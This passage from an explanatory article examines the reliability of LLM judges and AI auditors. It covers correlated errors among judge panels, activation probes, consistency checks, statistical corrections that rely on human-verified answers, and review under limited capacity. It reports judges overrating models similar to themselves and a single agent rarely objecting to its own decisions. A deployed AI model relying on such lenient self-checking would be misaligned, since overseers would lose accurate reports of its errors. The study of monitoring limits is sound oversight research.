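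Kim and colleagues then used some of the most accurate models as judges and counted another model's answer as right whenever it matched the judge's own. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated models more accurate than itself.

For example, suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and marks other models' answers as correct when they match its own. When the judge and another model are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A weaker model answers 60 questions correctly, all of them among the judge's 80. The judge credits those 60 plus 12 of the 20 that both got wrong, for a score of 72. A stronger model answers 90 correctly, including all of the judge's 80. The judge credits those 80 plus 6 of the 10 that both got wrong, but rejects the 10 correct answers that differ from its own, for a score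 of 86. The two scores differ by 14 points, although the models' real accuracy differs by 30.

A judge that weighs an answer on its merits might do better than one that looks for a match. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. They also gave the models multiple-choice versions of the questions and measured how alike two models were by

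$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs}-c_{exp}}{1-c_{exp}},$$

where $c_{obs}$ is how often the two give the same answer and $c_{exp}$ is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would. (The full version also uses the probabilities that each model assigns to the options.) For example, two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree 65% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 80% of the time, $\kappa$ is 0.42.

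Every judge gave higher marks to models more like itself, and the correlation held after controlling for those models' actual accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the small Qwen model scored lower on the multiple-choice versions (41% versus 51%).

Goel and colleagues tested whether errors grow more alike as models improve. They sorted 130 models into five bands of accuracy and compared each model with those in its band from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both question sets, and question difficulty explained little of the rise. The researchers did not establish the cause.

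Those models are now old, but newer ones show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, with an average error correlation of 0.56. Five smaller open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) were right 66% of the time, with a correlation of 0.20.

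Fewer errors can get through even when the correlation is higher, if each model makes fewer errors. With these averages, the formula gives a shared error in about 5% of cases for two of the stronger models and 16% for two of the weaker ones. But those shared errors make up about 60% of each stronger model's mistakes, compared with 47% for the weaker ones. As models improve, a second model may therefore leave fewer errors undetected but also catch a smaller share of the first model's errors.

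### Adding more judges

If judges erred independently, a majority vote among nine reasonably accurate ones would nearly always be right. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models decided whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took the majority label as correct.

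A panel of $k$ judges with average error correlation $\bar\rho$ is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine were worth $9/(1+8\times0.391)=2.18$. At that correlation, no number of extra judges could raise the figure above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual weaknesses would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if they were independent. On two similar collections, the panel was equivalent to 2.35 and 2.48 independent votes, and the best single judge was more accurate than the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or combining their votes with other established methods, closed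 at most 11% of the gap to the accuracy expected of independent judges. The one exception was an unstable method that sometimes did worse than a simple majority. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

Nine independent votes is a harsh standard, because some sentence pairs are hard for everyone. Kohli also simulated panels of ten people by drawing labels at random from the hundred that each pair had received. By the same formula, each panel was equivalent to only 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. Compared with those panels, the models had lost roughly half their independence, rather than the three quarters they had lost compared with nine independent votes.

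Larger panels had the same problem. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 models on questions from the same three sources and found 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. Asking one model repeatedly adds even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) repeatedly sampled the small model Qwen3-1.7B on a deliberately tricky test. The model's majority vote was right 46.3% of the time with one sample per question, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

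Treating correlated votes as separate evidence also makes an audit look more certain than it is. In one set of comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, ten judges each voted on 100 pairs of responses. A test that counted all 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference in 79% of repeated samples, while a test that counted each pair once did so in 52%.

The number of effective votes describes how much information a panel gives about an average, but it doesn't determine how often the majority is right. For example, suppose three models answer four yes-or-no questions. In the first case, all three are wrong on question 1, and each is wrong alone on one of the others. In the second case, all three are right on question 1, and a different pair is wrong on each of the others. In both cases, every model makes two errors and every pair shares exactly one, as expected if their errors were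 independent, so the formula gives three effective votes. But the majority is right on three questions in the first case and on only one in the second.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that correlations between pairs of models are not enough to determine how often a whole pool of models fails together. In a test of 67 models, all of them were wrong on 5.2% of 330 maths problems, whereas a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations had predicted about 2%.

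When models fail on the same question, the failure is less dangerous if their wrong answers differ, because the auditor can see that they disagree. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families never all agreed on a wrong answer in 530 maths problems. They did agree on an answer marked wrong for six of 198 advanced science questions, but two of those were grading errors. The other four came from shared conventions, such as the same modelling assumption in a chemistry calculation.

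Multiple-choice questions limit how many different wrong answers models can give. On questions about Colombian law, models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer. An auditor may therefore learn more by asking judge models for their own answers than by asking them to approve or reject a given one.

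### Reading internal activations instead of answers

Two models could reach the same wrong answer through different internal computations. If so, an auditor might find more independent evidence in their activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text, than in their answers. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict from these activations whether a claim is true, using examples already known to be true or false.

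Gorbett and colleagues compared probes with the models' own yes-or-no answers. They used 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, and five datasets ranging from simple facts to popular misconceptions. The models' answers produced false agreement on 30.2% of false claims, partly because the models said yes too readily. For a fairer comparison, the researchers raised the threshold for a "yes" until the answers accepted as many claims as the probes did.

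| | Overlap expected by chance | Extra overlap from correlated errors | False agreement | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models' answers, adjusted | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% | 0.25 |
| Probes | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% | 0.28 |

The probes reduced false agreement by 4.2 percentage points, and 3.9 of those came from the first column. They helped because each probe made fewer errors, not because two probes made different errors. A second type of probe reduced false agreement by 5.7 points, even though its errors were clearly more correlated than the answers' errors.

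The benefit also varied by dataset. False agreement fell from 21.0% to 10.2% on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that people often get wrong. There was no clear difference on simple facts, and the first type of probe did slightly worse than the answers on questions about a passage of text.

The probes had one advantage in this comparison because they had learned from labelled examples, while the models answered without any. The researchers also prevented the models from reasoning before they answered, so the results don't show whether probes would beat a current model that is allowed to reason first.

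### Choosing a judge from another developer

Many auditors choose a judge from a different developer, hoping it will make different mistakes. The most favourable evidence for this approach comes from Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. They had 21 models check their own and one another's answers on nine kinds of task. They measured a judge's benefit as the share of accepted answers that were correct minus the share of all answers that were correct. If a model gets 60 of 100 answers right and the judge accepts 54 of those and 12 of the wrong ones, 82% of accepted answers are correct, a gain of 22 percentage points. If the judge accepts the same 54 right answers but 24 wrong ones, the gain falls to 9 points.

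Checking generally helped most when the judge came from another family of models and least when a model checked itself. Judges that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

Studies that measure error correlations directly report less consistent results. The largest difference is in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online shopping.

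| Study | Task | Error correlation, same family or developer | Error correlation, different ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SynthAVE* | Checking product labels | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Chen | Mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen | Harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Kohli | Comparing sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Choosing the better response | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The results probably differ partly because the studies compare different kinds of pairs. The same-family pairs in *SynthAVE* seem to include the same model with different prompts, which is close to asking one judge twice. Kohli had only two pairs from the same developer, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each developer, the panel's worth fell from 2.18 votes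 to 1.93. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models estimate numerical quantities and found no clear difference between same-family pairs and other pairs.

Another difference is that Lu and colleagues' judges checked answers that a model had produced, while models in the other studies judged the same fixed items. A model may judge its own mistake to be correct, so using a judge from a different developer may help most when the alternative is letting a model check its own work.

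A judge built in a different way can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared LLM judges with two "decision models", which return only a probability for each permitted verdict. On the cases where the first decision model was most confident and wrong, 96.0% of the LLM judges' verdicts repeated its error. Independent errors would have produced about 50%. For the second decision model, the figure was 86.5%. Sending the less certain cases to an LLM judge raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge. Some of these "errors" may be disagreements with the human raters, who may have followed conventions that the written instructions left out.

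Mixing strong and weak judges does more to reduce the correlation between their errors. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of frontier models and smaller open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five of the smaller models to a panel of six frontier models raised its worth from 1.88 to 3.83 independent votes. On the main test, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (93.3%). On a safety test, where the frontier models were little more accurate than the smaller ones, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%. Li and colleagues found that replacing one or two strong but redundant judges with weaker ones could raise a small panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, but finding the right replacements required knowing the correct labels.

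Gorbett and colleagues' results help explain why lowering the correlation between models' errors can make so little difference. With their first type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

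Switching to a model from another family can lose most of its benefit if the new model is less accurate. By the formula, two models that each accept 20% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family, at a correlation of 0.26, lowers that to 8.2%. If the replacement accepts 25% of false claims, the rate is 9.5%. Two of the five families studied contained only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average, which made pairs from different families look worse. Even without them, changing family reduced false agreement by at most one percentage point.

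False agreement varied far more than that between individual pairs, from below 1% to 29%. Choosing the pair with the least correlated errors could make results worse, because such pairs often contained weak models. On simple facts, the least correlated pair had 4.9% false agreement, compared with 0.6% for the best pair.

### Catching shared errors through contradictions

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to prove, without knowing any correct answers, that two models share some errors. The auditor pairs opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72", and asks each model about the two claims separately. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if both models accept both claims, they have accepted the same false one. The share of pairs on which this happens is the consistency floor, and the rate of false agreement can't be lower than this.

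Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs. They both accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true claim. False agreement is 10%, and the consistency floor is 6%. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model rejects the true claim.

Gorbett and colleagues call it a shared flip when two models both accept the false statement in a pair of opposites and reject the true one. Two models that both say 61 is more than 72, and both deny that it is less, are as consistent as two models that answer correctly. If someone swapped the labels "true" and "false" on that pair, the same verdicts would count as a correct agreement. So no one can tell from the verdicts alone how many shared flips there are.

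If the two models both accept the same claim in 80 of the 100 pairs, false agreement must be between 6% and 80%, so the upper limit is loose. The researchers prove that nobody can narrow this range without assuming something about which claims are true.

The floor catches more false agreement when the models contradict themselves more often. With the models' unadjusted answers, it caught 71% to 98% of false agreement, depending on the dataset. Much of this was due to the models' tendency to say yes, which led them to accept both claims. Correcting for that tendency lowered the range to 30% to 78%. With probes, the floor caught 5% to 77%. The 5% came from questions about a passage of text, where 73% of the probes' false agreement consisted of shared flips.

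The researchers had trained those probes on both claims in each pair, which encouraged consistent answers. When they trained probes on only one claim from each pair, the floor included more of the shared errors on nearly every dataset. A developer who trains a model to be consistent could therefore lower the floor to near zero without removing the shared errors. The floor also depends on well-formed pairs, because if both claims in a pair are true, two models that correctly accept both will appear to share an error.

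The floor gives the minimum number of shared errors, but it doesn't show where the rest are. Gorbett and colleagues therefore trained a detector on the models' activations to rank the claims that two probes had both accepted. Given one shared error and one correct agreement from the same dataset, it ranked the error as more suspicious about 82% of the time. Of the 10% of claims it ranked most suspicious, 31% to 48% were shared errors, compared with 5% to 18% of claims chosen at random.

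A detector that used only one model's activations did as well as one that used both models'. The more accurate type of probe, trained only to tell true claims from false ones, did better, at about 90%. Checking the claims on which the less confident of the two probes was least sure gave 71%, or 77% with the other type of probe. This method needed no labels beyond those used to train the probes.

The detector was much less reliable on unfamiliar material. When the researchers trained it on four datasets and tested it on the fifth, the 82% fell to 64%. On TruthfulQA, 40% of the claims it flagged were shared errors, barely more than the 36% expected in a random selection. Its ranking was worse than chance for about one in six combinations of model pair and dataset. An auditor who uses a detector trained in another field therefore needs some verified answers from the new field to check whether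 it works there.

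## How many verified answers does an AI auditor still need, and which ones?

An answer is verified if a source the auditor trusts, usually a human expert, has established whether it is right. Verified answers can test a detector, and a small random sample of them can also correct the average of a much larger set of verdicts from an LLM judge. This works even for errors the judge shares with the model it is grading, because the verification comes from outside both models.

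### Correcting the judge's average

A judge can grade thousands of answers cheaply, but its average may be biased. A small verified sample avoids that bias but gives a noisy estimate, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains. A method called prediction-powered inference combines the two. Let $f$ be the judge's mark for an answer and $y$ the true mark, each 1 for right and 0 for wrong. If the judge alone has graded $N$ answers, and both the judge and experts have graded another $n$, the estimate of the model's score is

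$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-f_j).$$

The first term is the judge's average, and the second is the average correction on the verified sample.

Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. In a random sample of 200 others, the judge passes 152 (76%) and the experts pass 136 (68%). The judge's pass rate in the sample is 8 points too high, so subtracting 8 points from 80% gives a corrected estimate of 72%. The experts' marks alone would have given 68%. The corrected estimate is higher because the judge passed a smaller share of the 200 answers than of the 10,000, which suggests that the sample was, by chance, a little worse than the rest.

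If the judge was wrong about 30 of the 200 answers that experts verified, using the judge lowers the standard error from 3.3 to 2.7 percentage points. Without it, experts would have to verify about 300 answers for the same precision.

The estimate is right on average, however poor the judge is, if the verified sample is random and the experts are right. The method corrects only the overall score and doesn't show which of the judge's unverified verdicts are wrong. A very poor judge can make the estimate less precise than one based on the experts' marks alone, so an improved version weights the judge's marks, with the weight shrinking towards zero as they become less informative.

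### Why a judge rarely halves the work

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how many verified answers any such correction can save. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones, no unbiased method working from these marks can make $n$ randomly chosen verified answers worth more than $n/(1-\rho^2)$ without the judge, even with unlimited verdicts from it. The weighted estimator is already the best possible.

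Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the same relationship into a planning rule. If an audit would need $n^*$ verified answers without a judge, and the judge grades $N$ answers in all, the number needed is

$$n = \frac{n^*(1-\rho^2)}{1-\rho^2\,n^*/N}.$$

With $\rho^2=0.7$ and 2,000 judged answers, 65 verified answers do the work of 200. Unlimited judging would reduce the 65 only to 60.

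A squared correlation of 0.7 is out of reach when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. Let $b$ be the model's score and $A$ the share of answers on which the judge's mark is correct. Dorner and colleagues proved that

$$\text{if } 0.5 \le A \le b, \text{ then } \rho^2 \le 0.5,$$

so the judge can at most double the value of each verified answer.

For example, a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and a judge marks 90% of them correctly. The judge therefore makes 100 mistakes, as many as there are wrong answers. The most useful judge with this accuracy fails all 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, so every answer it passes is right and half of those it fails are wrong. Without the judge, the variance of the true marks is $0.9\times0.1=0.09$. Given the judge's marks, it is $0.5\times0.5=0.25$ for the fifth of the answers that the judge fails and zero for the rest, or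 0.05 on average. Each verified answer used with the judge is therefore worth $0.09/0.05=1.8$ verified answers without it.

Estimating this model's error rate to within 3 percentage points takes about 400 verified answers without the judge and about 220 with it. The judge reduces the number needed by a factor that approaches two as wrong answers become rarer. Other judges with the same accuracy save less because they miss some of the wrong answers.

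A judge's high agreement with the truth doesn't necessarily reduce the number of verified answers an auditor needs. If a model is right 95% of the time, a judge that fails a random 5% of the model's answers will agree with the truth 90.5% of the time. The judge's average pass rate will also match the model's accuracy, but its marks carry no information about which answers are wrong, so the auditor needs as many verified answers as before.

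A judge can even rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose it grades yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own, and it is right on 80 of 100 questions. One model gets those 80 and 5 others right, while a better one gets those 80 and 15 others right. The judge gives the first model 95 and the second 85, because it marks the mistakes they share with it as correct. Dorner and colleagues show that when a model is right wherever the judge is, correcting the judge's scores can raise the value of a verified answer by at most 12.5%.

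The factor-of-two limit applies to any cheap source of right-or-wrong marks, including crowd workers, and to a panel's majority vote. Adding judges may do little to improve that vote, since the 32 judges that Li and colleagues tested were together only about as informative as two independent ones.

Dorner and colleagues also calculated the largest possible saving factor for real judges. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the factor was below two, often well below, except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 chose the better of two chatbot responses, the factor came close to two for some models but never reached it.

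Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the factor slightly exceeded two when it graded a model about 5% less accurate, but not when it graded the stronger Claude 3.5. These models are old, but the theorem applies equally to new ones because it depends only on how the judge compares with the model it grades.

### Ways round the limit

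The limit loosens when the judge is better than the model. For the weighted estimator, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can at most quadruple the value of a verified answer. The judge could be better when a new model audits an older, cheaper one, or when checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

An auditor could also get round the limit by knowing the judge's error rates in advance. If the auditor knew exactly how often the judge marks wrong answers and right answers as wrong, they could correct its average in the same way as a flawed proxy for illness, and extra verdicts would keep helping. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, prove that this knowledge would multiply the value of $n$ verified answers by $1+(N/n)\rho^2$. With $\rho^2=0.5$, $n=200$ verified answers and $N=10{,}000$ judged ones, the factor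 is 26, compared with 1.96 when the auditor has to estimate the error rates.

In practice nobody knows these rates exactly, and Shen and colleagues also prove that fixing them at wrong values causes an error that more data doesn't remove. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are wrong, and the judge fails 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. It then fails 13.5% of all answers. An auditor who believes the judge fails only 8% of right answers would use its verdicts to estimate an error rate of $(0.135-0.08)/(0.80-0.08)=7.6\%$, about 1.5 times the true rate.

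Shen and colleagues' practical method therefore uses the verified sample to restrict each error rate to a plausible range. This reduces noise but introduces a small bias, so Dorner and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover the method. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe responses, the method reduced the squared error by up to about 9% compared with existing methods. A version that also grouped answers by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best existing method. Those gains are equivalent to having 1.1 and 1.4 times as many verified answers, and they were largest when few answers had been verified. They are useful, but far smaller than the gain from knowing the error rates exactly.

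An auditor might instead borrow error rates measured on another model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how this can give wrong results. Suppose a judge passes 90% of right answers from both of two models, but passes 40% of the first model's wrong answers and 60% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes more persuasively. The first model is right 70% of the time and the second 65%, so the judge passes 75% of the first model's answers and 79.5% of the second's. Correcting both pass rates with the first model's error rates gives estimated accuracies of 70% and 79%, which makes the worse model look better.

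Fiedler found a reversal of this kind in real data, when two judges graded two models' answers to biology questions. One measure of a judge's quality is the share of right answers it passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes. For one judge, this measure was 0.18 on the first model and 0.53 on the second. In simulations, a large enough difference between models made the borrowed correction worse than no correction. An auditor therefore needs verified answers from each model, at least until there is good evidence that the judge treats them alike.

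### Checking more where the judge is weak

The theorem also assumes that every answer has the same chance of verification. Judges are usually better on some kinds of answer than on others, so an auditor can verify fewer answers in total by checking more of the kinds the judge grades badly. In one of Kim's examples, the squared correlation is 0.8 for half of 1,000 answers and 0.3 for the other half. The best plan is to verify 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second, for a total of 94. A uniform sample would need about 101 by Kim's formula. Kim found savings of up to 12.9% when the judge was very good on one kind and nearly useless on the other, and barely 2% when the difference was moderate.

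*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives the best rule for choosing which answers to verify when verification costs more than judging. The chance of verifying an answer should never be zero, and it should be proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on similar answers. Above a certain level of expected error, the auditor should verify every answer. If the judge is wrong about 4% of short answers and 36% of long ones, the auditor should verify long answers three times as often, even though the judge's error rate on them is nine times as high.

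Their analysis also shows that a judge isn't always worth using. If the judge's marks get full weight and every answer has the same chance of verification, the judge helps only if its average squared error is smaller than the variance of the true marks, by a margin that depends on the costs. A judge that is right about 95% of answers has an average squared error of 0.05. If the model is also right 95% of the time, the variance is 0.0475, which is smaller than the judge's error, so it is better to have experts verify every answer the auditor uses.

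A judge that is weaker overall than the model it evaluates may still be stronger in some subjects, where the factor could exceed the limit. Dorner and colleagues checked this across MMLU's 57 subjects. The factor was below two in every subject when GPT-4 judged the stronger Claude model, but it exceeded two in six subjects when Claude judged GPT-4.

### When people check only what the auditor flags

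In everyday use, people tend to check only the outputs that an AI auditor flags. The problem of selective labels then returns, because the auditor's verdicts determine which answers people verify.

Suppose an auditor flags 100 of 1,000 outputs. People check all 100 and find that 60 are wrong. They also check a random 90 of the 900 unflagged outputs and find that 9 are wrong. Each flagged output counts once because all of them were checked, and each checked unflagged output counts ten times because only one in ten was checked. The estimated number of errors is $60+9\times10=150$, or 15% of all outputs.

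| Method | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weight by the chance of being checked | (60 + 90) / 1,000 | 15% |
| Errors among all checked outputs | 69 / 190 | 36% |
| Count only flagged errors | 60 / 1,000 | 6% |

The second method's estimate is too high because most of the checked outputs looked bad. The third method's estimate is too low because it assumes that the auditor missed nothing. The auditor caught only 60 of an estimated 150 errors, or 40%. Without the 90 random checks, people would have known only that the error rate was between 6% and 96%.

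The plausible range around the 15% estimate is roughly 10% to 20%, because each error found among the unflagged outputs counts as ten. All of that uncertainty comes from the unflagged outputs, so further checks should focus on them.

Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, prove that more checking doesn't correct the mistake in the table's second row. They consider a manager choosing the best of several systems, such as customer-service chatbots, with an LLM judge scoring every case and people checking some. They prove that the same judge scores can be consistent with different systems being best, so no amount of judging settles the choice without human checks. They also prove that if people check cases selectively and the manager ignores how they were selected, the estimate can settle on a wrong value, and the manager can keep choosing the wrong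 system, even as the number of checks grows without limit. In the example above, checking 19,000 of 100,000 outputs in the same proportions would still give 36%.

Their remedy adds weights to the basic estimator:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[f_i+\frac{a_i}{\pi_i}(y_i-f_i)\Big].$$

Here $N$ counts all outputs, $a_i$ is 1 if people checked output $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that they would check it. If 1 now means "wrong", the judge's flags give 100 errors. The checks remove 40 false alarms, and the nine missed errors add 90, so the total is again 150.

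Kim traces this kind of weighting to work published in 1952. It failed in the bail example because judges released people for reasons missing from the files and never released some kinds of defendant. Auditors can avoid both problems because they decide what to check. The weights are correct only if the chance of a check depends solely on recorded facts and the auditor records that chance at the time. If a supervisor picks out the odd-looking unflagged outputs to check, the weights will be wrong.

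Every output must also have some chance of being checked, and that chance shouldn't be tiny. If people had checked only nine of the 900 unflagged outputs, each error they found would have counted as 100 errors in the estimate.

Within these limits, Ao and colleagues also recommend checking more often where the judge's errors vary most. In their simulations, this cut the total cost of finding the best system by 48–50% compared with uniform checking, but the simulations had a built-in structure that real judges may not share. Some statistical methods also assume that earlier results never affect what is checked next, though *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes newer methods that allow this.

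### What a check of flagged items misses

*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) examines how much more remote jobs pay, using 35,618 LinkedIn job advertisements that a language model labelled as remote or not. The model would easily have passed the usual check, which is to read a sample of the jobs labelled remote, because it wrongly labelled fewer than 1% of non-remote jobs as remote.

But the model missed 55% of the remote jobs. It tended to catch those that mentioned remote work at the top of a short advertisement and miss those that mentioned it once in a long one. Long advertisements were usually for better-paid jobs, and among otherwise similar remote jobs, the missed ones paid about 8% more than those the model caught. As a result, the estimated pay gap was about 9%, while the corrected figure was about 15%. Farahat drew 200 new samples of the same size from the data, and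 the usual 95% confidence interval excluded the corrected figure in every one.

Farahat's remedy is to have readers check both labelled and unlabelled jobs without seeing the salary. Missed remote jobs are hard to find because they are scattered among the much larger number that aren't remote, so one reading could represent as many as 300 advertisements. Some inconclusive evidence also suggested that a reader who could see the salary was more inclined to call well-paid jobs remote.

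### When there are more cases than the auditor can review

An AI auditor can also run out of capacity and leave some decisions unreviewed. Arslan (2026) simulated this in *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*, using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to allocate hospital beds after a disaster. As in a paired-input audit, patients came in pairs that differed only in an irrelevant trait, such as nationality or religion, and a pair counted as biased if the two patients received different outcomes.

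In one arrangement, a single agent assessed patients, allocated beds and audited its own decisions. In the other, nine agents divided the work, and two of them did only auditing. The share of biased pairs was similar, at 6.9% with one agent and 6.1% with nine. But the single agent objected to less than 1% of its own decisions, while the separate auditors objected to 7% to 62% of decisions, depending on the rule they were checking.

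With enough capacity, the separate auditors reviewed every biased pair and recognised the bias in 81.6% of them. When limited to one review per time step, they reviewed 65.6% of the biased pairs and recognised the bias in 85.7% of those. The share of biased pairs that nobody caught rose from 18.4% to 43.8%, almost entirely because fewer pairs were reviewed.

The finding that the auditors judged equally well under pressure rests on few cases. The percentages imply that the overloaded auditors reviewed 21 biased pairs and caught 18, so their true success rate could be from about 65% to 95%. Human reviewers might also tire as the queue grows, whereas there is no obvious reason for a longer queue to worsen the judgment of a language model that handles each case in a separate call.

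Arslan then reran the overloaded cases, with auditors first reviewing decisions that denied treatment or mentioned a protected trait such as religion in their stated reasons. With the same capacity, they reviewed 91.7% of biased pairs instead of 65.6%. The share of biased pairs that nobody caught fell from 43.8% to 20.8%, but that difference could be due to chance ($p=0.092$). Arslan doesn't report how often the auditors wrongly objected to fair decisions, so the benefit of reviewing in this order is uncertain.

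If an auditor outside a simulation reviewed decisions purely in order of risk, bias that leaves no trace in the stated reasons would also stay at the back of the queue, and nobody would know how much of it there was. To follow Ao and colleagues' rule that every case needs some chance of a check, the auditor could reserve part of the capacity for random reviews. An auditor who can review 100 of 1,000 decisions a day could give 80 reviews to the riskiest cases and 20 to a random sample of the other 920. Twenty reviews, each representing 46 decisions, are too few to learn much about a single day, but after 50 days the auditor would have 1,000 random checks of the decisions that seemed safe.
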